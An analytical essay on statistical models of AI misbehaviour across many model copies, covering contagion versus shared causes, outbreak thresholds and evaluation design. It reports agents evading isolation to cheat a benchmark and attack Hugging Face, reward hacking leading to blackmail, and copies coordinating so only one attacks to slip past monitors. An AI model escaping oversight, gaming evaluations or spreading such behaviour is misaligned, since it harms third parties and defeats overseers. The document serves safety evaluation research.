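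Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of episodes when it works alone, and in 20% when its files contain a note in which another copy recommends the misbehaviour. If copy A leaves such a note whenever it misbehaves and copy B reads A's files, both misbehave with probability 0.001 × 0.2, or 0.02%. The probability would be 0.0001% if the two copies worked separately.

Contact of this kind will probably become more common. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents may come to interact with one another more than people interact with each other or with agents.

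### The Pólya urn

An urn holds one red ball and 99 white ones. Somebody draws a ball at random, then puts it back with ten more of the same colour before the next draw. This setup is called a Pólya urn. Here each draw represents an episode, and a red ball represents misbehaviour. The first draw is red with probability 1%. If it is red, 11 of the 110 balls are then red, so the second draw is red with probability 10%. After two reds, the probability is 21/120, or 17.5%.

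An observer knows the urn's contents at the start, so no hidden cause links the draws. They depend on one another only because earlier draws affect later ones.

Counted in units of ten balls, the urn starts with α = 0.1 red and β = 9.9 white, and gains one unit after each draw. For two draws,

P(1, 1) = α/(α + β) × (α + 1)/(α + β + 1),

P(1, 0) = α/(α + β) × β/(α + β + 1),

P(0, 1) = β/(α + β) × α/(α + β + 1).

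The first probability equals the mean of θ² when θ comes from a Beta(α, β) distribution. This is the probability of misbehaviour in both episodes if they share an unknown rate θ and have no contact. The last two probabilities both equal the mean of θ(1 − θ). Each pattern of two episodes therefore has the same probability under the urn as under the shared rate.

For three draws, two reds followed by a white have the probability

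α/(α + β) × (α + 1)/(α + β + 1) × β/(α + β + 2).

Changing the order of the draws only rearranges the numerators, so the product doesn't change. In the shared-rate model, the probability of each order is the mean of θ²(1 − θ), or B(α + 2, β + 1)/B(α, β), which simplifies to the same product. In the example, this probability is 0.0825% for each of the three orders. The same holds for longer sequences, because each denominator depends only on the number of earlier draws, and the set of numerators depends only on the total numbers of reds and whites. The number of reds therefore has exactly the beta-binomial distribution.

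The urn's draws are exchangeable, so de Finetti's theorem implies that some mixture matches them. Researchers therefore cannot distinguish this kind of contagion from a shared cause by counting failures, or even by recording every outcome in order. After *k* failures in *n* episodes, the probability that the next episode fails is (α + *k*)/(α + β + *n*) under both accounts. With a shared cause, this is an observer's estimate of a rate that never changed, whereas in the urn the earlier outcomes changed the probability itself.

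### Data that can separate them

An operator who wants to reduce the failures needs to know which account is right. Closing the channels between copies stops contagion but does nothing about a fault in the weights. The two accounts disagree once some copies have no contact with the others:

| After 100 failures in a group of 1,000 episodes | Shared cause | Contagion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in the group's next 1,000 episodes | 99 | 99 |
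| Expected failures in a second group of 1,000, with the same weights but no contact with the first | 99 | 10 |

Under contagion, the second group starts with a fresh urn and has a 63% chance of no failures, whereas under a shared cause it is practically certain to have at least one.

Message logs can help measure how copies influence one another if they record what each copy read before it acted. But comparing copies that read a message with copies that didn't can mislead, because the copies that sought it out may already have been inclined to misbehave. An evaluator can avoid this by inserting the message into the contexts of randomly chosen copies and running every copy, with or without the message, in isolation. The difference in failure rates between the two groups then estimates the message's effect.

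The timing of incidents is of limited help in distinguishing contagion from a shared propensity to fail. In the shared frailty model, an incident raises the estimated hazard and clean time lowers it. If copies influenced one another so that their actual hazard rose and fell by the same factors, the incident times would follow the same distribution. But the Pólya urn is unusual because good behaviour spreads as readily as bad. If an urn starts with 1 red ball (a failure) and 99 white, and gains ten red balls after a red draw but nothing after a white one, the probability of drawing red then white is 0.90%, while that of white then red is 0.99%. The draws are no longer exchangeable, and failures tend to become more frequent. A sudden rise in failures just after a particular message is also hard to reconcile with a constant rate.

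Restraint can spread between real agents too. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* describes agents that copied one agent's refusal from a shared notebook. Because the refusals had a common origin, they are much weaker evidence about the model's disposition than independent refusals would be. Someone who knew only how many agents had refused might mistake them for independent objections.

### The message board of July 2026

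The largest documented case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking exercises. The company meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report for METR that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an improvised message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, mostly about ways to cheat on the benchmark. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

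The mechanism cannot be inferred from the count of 700 in 1,200. Suppose one observer thinks that the agents shared an unknown probability of joining, with every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible. Each count from 0 to 1,200 then has probability 1/1,201. A second observer thinks that the agents copied one another, like draws from a Pólya urn that starts with one red and one white ball, where each ball drawn is returned with another of the same colour. This also gives every count a probability of 1/1,201, so a count of 700 does not favour either explanation over the other. Independent decisions could also have produced this count. If each agent had joined independently with probability 58%, the probability of exactly 700 joining would have been 2.3%.

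The share of agents that joined the attack also depends on which agents are counted. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it, compared with at most a few per cent of all the agents that OpenAI launched.

Wijk and colleagues could say more because they had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, and could trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They found many shared causes. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. The benchmark's developers estimate that this is true of 30–40% of its targets.

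But the transcripts also show copies influencing one another. On 11 July, participation climbed from about 20% to over 90% after one agent announced a way into Hugging Face's systems and another posted a working version. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agent cited both a cause in its own context, the impossible task, and the behaviour of other copies.

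An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about how the benchmark would score them, 25 had an assignment from another agent or were dividing up work, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The categories overlap, and the investigators didn't have time to check the results closely. If the results are roughly right, most agents already had their own motive, and the board gave them an opportunity to act on it.

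Transcripts can help show whether agents behave alike because they share a disposition or because one copied another. In one harmless case, an agent created a personal inbox on the board on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first inbox. When a third inbox appeared the next day, another agent inspected it within minutes and wrote that it would adopt the convention. The first two inboxes look like the product of a shared disposition, while the agent that adopted the convention was plainly copying, a difference that a count of inboxes would not reveal.

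The board had a predecessor, which lost its messages on 6 July when OpenAI replaced the server that held it. By the end of 8 July, agents launched after the replacement had built two new boards, and the agent that built the second didn't know of the first. This resembles the test with a second, isolated group, although nobody designed it as one. The old messages can't explain the new boards, so the tendency to build them must come from the weights or the tasks.

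How strongly the agents influenced one another is still uncertain. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the agents that found it may have been unusually easy to persuade. The board's early growth fits this. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted, and after six hours, 76 had. If each agent had kept recruiting others at the same rate, thousands would have posted by then. The transcripts cover only agents that used the board, so there is no isolated group to compare them with.

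### How a rare disposition could become common

The July agents spread methods of cheating on a benchmark. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that dangerous goals could spread in a similar way. A model might be benign in nearly every context but adopt a harmful long-term goal in a few that arise only in deployment, for instance when it has an ambitious task with real-world resources. Tests before release would probably miss these contexts.

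A copy with such a goal has a reason to pass it on, because more copies working towards the goal make success more likely. It could influence others through shared code or the internet, or by secretly changing the instructions and memory files they receive. A copy might also pass on bad behaviour without intending to, if others imitate what they find in their context. As an example of a character trait that spread during deployment, Redwood Research cites a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself MechaHitler on the social network X.

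A schemer has to behave well through nearly all of its testing while hiding what it wants. In Redwood Research's scenario, the model passes because it has nothing to hide yet, so it needs less skill at deception. Redwood considers this the most plausible route in the near future to a model that consistently works against its developers. It considers that outcome quite unlikely with current models, because they are unreliable and poor at stealth and long-term planning.

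Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, lists several constraints on the spread of misalignment between copies. Copies communicate mainly through text, which automated monitors or employees can read. The model doesn't seem to encode its reasoning, and recent models struggle to invent ciphers that a monitor couldn't break. A first attempt to spread misalignment might fail and still be noticed. If the relevant text reached hundreds of copies over a few days, Anthropic thinks at least one person would probably come across it. Plans made on the open internet would get less scrutiny, but the same safeguards would apply once copies inside the company acted on them.

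The argument from hundreds of copies is strong only if the chances of detection are independent. If a monitor has an independent 1% chance of catching the text in each of 300 transcripts, it has a 95% chance of catching at least one. But if the monitor can't recognise the text, it misses all 300. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August report puts manual review at about 50 transcripts a week, so automated filters do most of the reviewing. Wijk and colleagues found the messages on the July board hard to interpret without a lot of context. However, Anderson notes that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitors for those evaluations, so that incident doesn't show monitors failing.

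Redwood Research largely agrees with Anthropic about Mythos Preview but expects the protection to be short-lived. One of the main constraints is the model's limited skill at making long plans and carrying them out unnoticed, and Redwood thinks this will probably stop being a barrier soon. It doubts that a record without earlier attempts would then be reassuring, because that record would come from less capable models. It also doesn't expect failed attempts to give reliable warning, since a misaligned copy might wait for a good opportunity.

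Anderson cites experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that the spread of bad ideas between agents is currently easy to mitigate. Anderson also cites experiments by Weckbecker and colleagues on hidden associations that would be much harder to filter.

Communication also undermines a calculation elsewhere in Anthropic's update. Suppose a model decides independently on each of *n* good opportunities whether to attack. Even if it attacks with the probability that maximises its chance of attacking exactly once, that chance is only (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹, which falls towards 37% as *n* grows. Anthropic infers that a model that attacks at all would probably do so more than once, giving its monitors several chances to catch it. But copies that exchange messages could agree that exactly one of them will attack. Their decisions would then be negatively correlated, which is impossible if they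 are independent given the weights. Agents on the July board already assigned owners to shared work and used holds and vetoes, though these sometimes broke down.

### From a fixed rate to a process

Redwood Research wants risk assessments to consider whether a model's motives stay stable during deployment. For a statistical model, this means replacing the fixed rate θ with a share of misbehaving copies that changes over time. The probability that the next copy misbehaves then depends on how many already do.

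The simplest model of this influence comes from epidemiology. Let *R* be the average number of other copies that one misbehaving copy causes to misbehave when nearly all the rest are behaving well. If *R* is below 1, each spontaneous case leads to an average of 1 + *R* + *R*² + …, or 1/(1 − *R*), cases, including itself. If *R* is above 1, the spread may still die out by chance. Otherwise it grows until so many copies are affected that each new case causes fewer than one more on average, and then it dies down.

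The table assumes a fleet of 30,000 copies, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of misbehaving spontaneously, so the expected number of spontaneous cases is 0.3. It also assumes that a misbehaving copy is equally likely to reach any other copy, and that the number it causes to misbehave has a Poisson distribution. The chance that one case spreads widely then equals the share of the fleet that misbehaves if it does.

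| *R* | Chance that a case takes off, and share of the fleet affected if it does | Expected misbehaving copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 18% | about 270 |
| 1.5 | 58% | about 2,800 |

The tipping point is at *R* = 1. A new shared folder, or a model slightly better at persuading its copies, could raise *R* from 0.9 to 1.1 and multiply the expected number of misbehaving copies by about 90. A test of 1,000 isolated episodes measures only spontaneous misbehaviour, so it would have the same 99% chance of showing no failure in every row of the table.

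When *R* is 1.5, the same weights lead to misbehaviour in at most a handful of copies with probability 84%, and in about 17,500 copies with probability 16%. No fixed θ describes both outcomes. A two-class mixture could reproduce the counts, but its class is drawn once, in training, whereas an outbreak can occur by chance in any deployment, and the operator can make it less likely by closing channels. The affected share of 58% also happens to equal 700 out of 1,200, so influence between copies is another mechanism that fits the July count.

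Real copies don't mix this evenly. Hundreds of agents can read one post on a message board within an hour, so whether misbehaviour spreads may depend on a few posts. And because all copies have the same weights, a message that persuades one is likely to persuade others in similar contexts. *R* therefore depends partly on the weights, and uncertainty about it applies to the whole fleet. An evaluator who gives *R* a 10% chance of being 1.5 and a 90% chance of being 0.5 should expect about 280 misbehaving copies on average, nearly all of them from the case where *R* is 1.5.

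## What data from one model can and cannot separate

Repeated sampling from one model can estimate that model's misbehaviour rate and separate variation between contexts from sampling noise. It can't show how the rate varies from one trained model to another, because all the samples come from the same weights. To set a prior for the next model, or a value for the correlation that shared weights produce, an evaluator needs either data from several trained models or an assumption about how the rate varies between models.

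### Why more episodes don't help

Let φ stand for the parameters that describe how the misbehaviour rate θ varies between trained models, such as α and β for a beta curve. If an evaluator runs *n* episodes of one model and *k* of them fail, the observed pattern has probability θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for a known θ, whatever φ is. A parameter is identifiable if different values of it give the data different probability distributions, so φ is not identifiable from the outcomes of one fixed set of weights.

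The evaluator doesn't know θ, so we also need the likelihood of φ, which is the probability of the observed pattern after averaging over θ:

L(φ) = ∫₀¹ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ f(θ | φ) dθ,

where f(θ | φ) is the density of rates among trained models. An average can't exceed the largest of the values that go into it, and θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is largest at θ = *k*/*n*. The best-fitting population is therefore always one in which every training run produces exactly the observed rate. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance between models is zero if one episode in 1,000 fails, and it is also zero if 900 fail. An estimate that is the same for every possible result contains no information.

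A longer test doesn't change this. As *n* grows, θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ narrows to a spike at the model's true rate, and L(φ) becomes proportional to the height of the population's curve at that rate. Measuring one model's rate more precisely doesn't reveal how much rates vary between models.

Even knowing the population mean helps very little in estimating the variance across training runs. Suppose the log odds of misbehaviour are normally distributed across runs, with a known mean. One perfectly measured model then gives one squared deviation from that mean, and a 95% interval for the variance extends from 0.2 times to about 1,000 times that squared deviation.

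The same problem affects the hierarchical formula that adds a baseline μ, a term *U* for the weights, a term *V* for the context and an interaction *W*. Data from one model determine only the sum μ + *U* and, for each context, the sum *V* + *W*. If a prompt leads the model to misbehave in half of its runs, it may tend to cause misbehaviour in every model or only in this one. To find out, the evaluator has to give the same prompts to other models.

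The variance *v* of a shared frailty is out of reach for the same reason. If *d* copies first misbehave at times *t*₁ to *t*_d, the probability density of that record is

*Z*h(*t*₁) × … × *Z*h(*t*_d) × e^(−*Z*ΣΛ).

The frailty *Z* and the baseline hazard *h* appear only as a product, because ΣΛ is a sum of integrals of *h*. The record therefore can't separate a high frailty from a high baseline. If the baseline is constant but unknown, averaging over *Z* can only lower the best achievable likelihood, so the estimate of *v* is again always zero. Demographers can estimate frailty variance because their data contain many frailties, whereas a fleet has only one.

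### Prompts and repeats within one model

The variation inside one model is much easier to measure. The evaluator draws *K* prompts at random and runs each of them *R* times. Let *y*ₖ be the share of failures for prompt *k*, and ȳ the average of these shares. The shares vary partly because prompts have different failure probabilities and partly because *R* runs give only a rough estimate of each probability. The variance of the shares is

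*A* = Σ(*y*ₖ − ȳ)² / (*K* − 1),

and the sampling variance of a single run is, on average,

*B* = [*R*/(*R* − 1)] × Σ*y*ₖ(1 − *y*ₖ) / *K*.

Averaging *R* runs divides the sampling variance by *R*, so an unbiased estimate of the variance between prompts is *A* − *B*/*R*.

Suppose two models each fail 12 times in 100 runs, with ten runs on each of ten prompts:

| | Failures on each prompt | Variance of the shares (*A*) | Part due to chance (*B*/*R*) | Variance between prompts |
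|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 8, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.073 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Model 2 | 2, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 1 | 0.004 | 0.011 | below zero, so taken as 0 |

For the first model, differences between prompts account for about 61% of the variance of a single outcome. The second model's failures are, if anything, spread more evenly than expected by chance.

With one run per prompt, *R*/(*R* − 1) divides by zero, and no other formula can replace it. As with the random-error and triggered models, the number of failures has the same binomial distribution whether all prompts are equally risky or a few are certain to cause failure. Two runs per prompt can distinguish these cases, because the chance that both fail is the average of the squared failure probabilities, which is higher when the risk is concentrated.

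For a fixed number of runs, repeating prompts makes the estimate of θ somewhat less precise. With the first model's variances and 1,000 runs in total, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points for 1,000 prompts run once each, 1.3 points for 500 prompts run twice, and 2.7 points for 100 prompts run ten times. Running each prompt twice is therefore a way to estimate both quantities with little loss of precision in θ.

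Published studies differ widely in how many prompts they use and how many answers they collect per prompt. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives 168 prompts to each of three models, with eight answers per prompt. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, uses eight prompts with 150 answers each. One of its models, further trained on harmless aesthetic preferences, gave 918 coherent answers, of which 54 (5.9%) were misaligned. If differences between prompts accounted for only a tenth of the variance, those 918 answers would estimate the rate over new prompts about as precisely as 74 independent answers. Under the same assumption, the 1,344 answers from each model in the first study would be equivalent to about 790.

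### Systematic and random errors in one model

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use repeated sampling to ask whether advanced AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They split a model's error on each question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The main result is error-incoherence, the share of total error due to variance. It is 0 if a model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

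For multiple-choice questions, they measure bias and variance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution is from another. Bias is how far the model's average distribution over the options is from the correct answer, and variance is how far the individual distributions are from that average. For programming tasks, they record which tests a model's code passes and compare that list with a perfect one. For open-ended safety questions, which have no single correct answer, they convert the answers into vectors and measure only the variance.

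The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about topics such as self-preservation and accepting changes to a model's training objectives. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function.

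In all these settings, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length, the longer half was much less consistent but similarly accurate, so the trend isn't only because hard questions need more thought. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In the optimiser experiment, bias fell faster than variance as the models grew. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in inverse proportion to their number and left the bias unchanged.

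Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like models coherently pursuing goals nobody trained them to pursue. They add that a badly chosen training goal could still make bias the larger part of the error.

To compute bias, Hägele and colleagues keep one model fixed and average over its sampled answers and, for the science and general-knowledge questions, over the worked examples in its prompt. The textbook decomposition instead retrains a model many times and averages over the randomness of training. The bias Hägele and colleagues report is therefore neither the part of misalignment that lies in the weights nor the variance between trained models.

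We can see what this leaves out by applying the decomposition to misbehaviour, with squared error and "no misbehaviour" as the correct outcome. In a context where the model misbehaves with probability *p*, the squared bias is *p*², the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and they add up to *p*. Over all contexts, variance as a share of error is

(1 − θ)(1 − ρ_c),

where ρ_c is again the correlation that a shared context produces when the weights are known. For rare misbehaviour, error-incoherence is therefore close to 1 − ρ_c. It is 0.99 for the random-error model, which fails with probability 1% everywhere, and 0 for the triggered model. Both factors describe one set of weights, and neither involves any other model that training might have produced.

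Suppose one training recipe always produces a model that misbehaves in every context, while another produces such a model half the time and a well-behaved one the other half. Misbehaviour rates vary between training runs only under the second recipe, but an evaluator who tests one bad model from each recipe will find a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 0 for both.

A model with high incoherence may still have a goal. A model that deliberately sabotages one task in a hundred, chosen at random, has an incoherence of 0.99 even if every act of sabotage serves the same plan.

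### How many training runs an estimate needs

An evaluator needs more than one trained model to estimate the variance between models. Suppose a developer repeats the same training recipe *M* times with different random seeds and measures each model's misbehaviour rate, or its log odds, almost exactly. If these values are normally distributed with variance σ² and their sample variance is *s*², then (*M* − 1)*s*²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with *M* − 1 degrees of freedom. With five runs, the middle 95% of that distribution lies between 0.48 and 11.1, so the 95% confidence interval for σ² extends from about 0.36 to 8.3 times *s*².

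| Training runs | Lower end of the 95% interval, as a multiple of the estimate | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 1,018 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 39.5 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 1.3 |

If the evaluator measures each rate from a limited number of episodes, some of the spread is sampling noise. The evaluator can subtract this noise in the same way as for prompts, but doing so makes the estimate even less certain.

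Normality is an optimistic assumption. If training produces a systematically misaligned model 1% of the time and a sound one otherwise, there is a 95% chance that five runs will all produce sound models. The evaluator would then find little variance between runs and, by trusting the interval in the table, rule out the case that matters most. An evaluator would need 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned model. Researchers can retrain a small model that often, but no developer will do so with its largest model.

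### Experiments with new training seeds

Several recent experiments have repeated the last stage of training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. The model could still pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. Learning to cheat also made it misbehave in unrelated situations, for example by blackmailing someone to stop a monitoring system or framing a colleague for breaking the law.

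Jose and Stastny tested whether they could prevent this by first training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that present such cheating as acceptable. They ran the final training five times without the documents and four times with them, and gave each resulting model a misalignment score averaged over ten measures. The scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents and from 0.37 to 0.55 with them, so the documents appear to have made the problem worse.

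The error bars in the paper's main chart are based on evaluation samples pooled from all the runs of a condition. Jose and Stastny warn in an appendix that this can understate the variation between runs, so they repeat the comparison with each run as a single data point. Nine runs can be divided into a group of five and a group of four in 126 ways, and only the actual division separates the scores this completely. That gives a *p*-value of 1/126, or 0.008, the lowest possible for a comparison of this size.

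Nine runs were enough to show that the averages differ, but too few to measure the spread precisely. The two ranges suggest standard deviations of roughly 0.05 and 0.09. With five runs, an estimate of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.03 to 0.14, and some of the spread must be evaluation noise.

The distribution of scores may also have more than one cluster. Misalignment rose when a run began to cheat, and it did not rise in runs that never learned to cheat. If only some runs of a training recipe learned to cheat, the recipe would produce two groups of models, and the average score would not describe either group.

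*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found a much larger spread when it measured how consistency training changes the misalignment of models that already have a known fault. With one method, the misalignment rate of models that cheat for reward fell by 27.7 percentage points on average, but the standard deviation across runs was 28.6 points, and the rate rose in roughly a fifth of the runs. A developer who saw an improvement in one run could therefore predict little about the result of a second.

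Readers can't learn even this much from many experiments. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeats its experiments with three seeds by default and reports the mean. The mean is more reliable than a single result, but readers need the three separate values to estimate the spread. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* reports misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% for three models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, respectively. The higher rate for finance may be due to the data or an unlucky seed, and readers can't separate the two with only one model per dataset.

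Research on performance has gone further in measuring both sources of variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) changed only the seed, which set the order of the training data and some of the starting weights. The questions stayed the same and the models always chose the most probable token, so any difference had to come from training. This variation was about twice the size of the usual error bar, which covers only the choice of questions.

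*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) retrained programs that control a robot arm and also tested the same trained program repeatedly. Four versions of one program, SmolVLA, trained with different random seeds, succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of ten attempts. The variance of these counts is 8.25, about three times what chance would produce if all four had the same success rate. The versions seem to differ mainly in whether the arm starts to move at all. Versions of another program, ACT, differed no more than expected by chance. The variation between training runs therefore depends on the training method, so an estimate from one method may not apply to another.

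All the runs in Jose and Stastny's experiment also began from the same Llama model, which Meta had trained once. They show how much the final stage of training varies given that starting point, but not how much the earlier and far more expensive stage varies, because they include only one draw of it. That earlier stage may well matter. Jose and Stastny found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented the wider misalignment, while Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from such instructions in the models they tested.

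### Successive releases as replicates

Nobody retrains the largest models just to collect statistics, so we can look instead at the models that companies release anyway. In a simulated exercise at AISI, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers outside its assignment and completed the attack in 29.2% of runs. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. The Next Web reported both figures in September 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, and noted that OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks were off for Astra.

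The two models' odds of misbehaviour differ by a factor of six. If we treat the models as random draws from one population, the estimated standard deviation of the log odds is 1.3, but the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 41. At the upper end, nearly all models would misbehave either always or never.

But the models aren't random draws. Replicates have to be exchangeable, and these aren't, because Astra is newer and more capable than Sol. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so if Sol attempted it as often as Astra but failed more, the comparison would partly measure competence.

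Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that attempts to misuse the model succeeded less than half as often as with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and that deceptive behaviour also fell by more than half. But when external testers gave the model the beginning of a transcript in which it was already sabotaging its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage. Which model misbehaves more often therefore depends on the context, so the two releases differ in the interaction *W* and not just in *U*.

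A trend makes the spread between releases hard to interpret. Suppose five successive models misbehave in 8%, 4%, 2%, 1% and 0.5% of episodes. An evaluator who treats them as exchangeable would expect the sixth to be near 2%, give or take a factor of three. One who thinks the developer halves the rate with each release would expect 0.25%, with almost no unexplained variation. The data fit the second account better, but five points can't show whether the trend would continue under a new training method.

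Developers also respond to what they find. Anthropic tested snapshots of Mythos Preview throughout later training. When asked to look for security flaws, earlier versions sometimes inserted flaws and presented them as existing ones. Anthropic's monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour of this kind in fewer than 0.0002% of those versions' completions, and no clear instance in the final model. The snapshots aren't independent replicates, because each inherits most of its weights from the one before. If a company corrects or discards snapshots that do badly, its released models will vary less than the raw results of training.

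Comparing rates of misbehaviour also requires matching contexts and units. The system card reports attempts to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes, and attempts to circumvent restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions in internal use. The two figures come from different tasks and model versions and count trials differently, so their ratio isn't an estimate of improvement. A comparison based only on the 24-hour test before internal release would also have missed the most concerning behaviours, which Anthropic says emerged only in later monitored use.

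Releases can still inform a prior if the evaluator models the known differences between them, such as developer, training method and date, and assumes that the releases are otherwise exchangeable. But each added term leaves less information for estimating the remaining variance. Fitting a straight-line trend to five releases leaves three degrees of freedom, so the 95% interval for that variance runs from 0.32 to 14 times the estimate.

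### What the levels in HiBayES represent

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides software for hierarchical models of this kind. AISI developed it for AI evaluations in general, so its examples measure correct answers instead of misbehaviour. The framework groups repeated attempts by question, questions by subdomain (such as one programming benchmark), and subdomains by domain (such as coding). The evaluator usually gives the same tasks to several language models, which form a further level.

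The software estimates all these levels together. When a subdomain has few results, its estimate also draws on results from related subdomains, which pulls it towards their average. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, because there are more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model gives the two domains equal weight, so its overall figure is midway between them. The two overall figures reflect different mixes of contexts, and the evaluator still has to decide which mix resembles real use.

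Another example uses 11,650 attempts by four models at the tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for agents. The models usually passed all their attempts at a task or failed them all, so Luettgau and colleagues give each task its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. *R* is ten here, which is enough to separate differences between tasks from sampling noise.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with simpler methods. Methods that ignored the hierarchy gave biased estimates and could show false differences between AI models. A bootstrap that resampled whole groups accounted for the hierarchy, but its estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times as sensitive to the amount of data as the hierarchical model's.

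The units at the language-model level are named products, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which come from different companies and different training recipes. The variance at this level describes how much such products differ, but a fleet forecast needs the variance that would appear if one company trained the same model repeatedly. Adding a level for repeated training runs would be easy in the software, but the evaluator would still have to supply the runs.

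The example with those two products also shows how much the prior matters when there are so few units. Its prior for the standard deviation between models, on the log-odds scale, is a half-normal distribution with scale 0.1, which puts 95% of the probability below 0.2. For the four models on GAIA, the scale is 0.5, which puts 95% below about 1. If an evaluator applied these priors to AISI's results for Astra and Sol, whose log odds differ by 1.8, the conclusions would depend heavily on which one they chose. That difference would be more than six standard deviations from zero, and so practically impossible, if the standard deviation between models were 0.2, whereas it would be unremarkable if the standard deviation were 1.

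Luettgau and colleagues chose their priors for benchmark scores. They recommend simulating data from a prior before using it, and that simulation would reveal the problem. Running more episodes with Astra and Sol would not settle which prior is right, because the comparison would still contain only two models.

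## Setting the prior probability of systematic misalignment

Testing one model can't show how often training produces systematically misaligned models, and comparing a few models tells us little more. An evaluator forecasting a fleet's behaviour therefore has to set π, the prior probability of systematic misalignment, partly by judgement. In the two-class mixture, the probability of mass failure is roughly π, so an error in π causes an error of about the same size in the forecast of mass failure.

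### What has to be elicited

The two-class mixture also needs two misbehaviour rates, θ₁ for a misaligned model and θ₀ for a sound one. The everyday errors of existing models give some idea of θ₀. There is little data on θ₁, because developers try not to make misaligned models. Yet test results depend heavily on θ₁, since a misaligned model that misbehaves in 90% of episodes would fail almost any test, while one that misbehaves in 0.01% would pass most of them.

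Both π and θ₁ may vary between training runs. Statisticians describe such variation with a hyperprior, a prior over the parameters that govern how dispositions differ from one trained model to another. Suppose one expert is sure that a training recipe produces a misaligned model 10% of the time. A second expert thinks there is a 20% chance that the recipe is faulty and produces misaligned models half the time, and an 80% chance that it never produces them. Both experts give π = 10% for a single model, but the first gives a 1% probability that two runs of the recipe both produce misaligned models, and the second gives 5%. After one misaligned model, the first expert still expects a 10% chance of another, while the second expects 50%. This difference matters to a company that plans to retrain after a failure, but not for a fleet that runs on one set of weights.

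### Asking about things that somebody could observe

Elicitation means turning an expert's knowledge into probabilities. Statisticians generally advise against asking for a parameter such as π directly, because it has a meaning only within a statistical model, and the expert may have a different one in mind. For example, researchers might use "misaligned model" to mean an AI that plots against its developers or one that only cheats on hard tasks. Asking about observable events avoids much of this confusion.

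For example, an evaluator could ask for the probability that a new model misbehaves in one randomly chosen episode, and the probability that it misbehaves in a second, unrelated episode if it did so in the first. If θ₀ is close to zero, the first answer is π × θ₁ and the second is θ₁, so answers of 1% and 80% imply that θ₁ is 0.8 and π is 1.25%. To set the hyperprior, the evaluator could also ask how likely a second training run with a new random seed is to produce a model that fails in most episodes, if the first run did. An answer of 40% implies a correlation of about 0.39 between runs.

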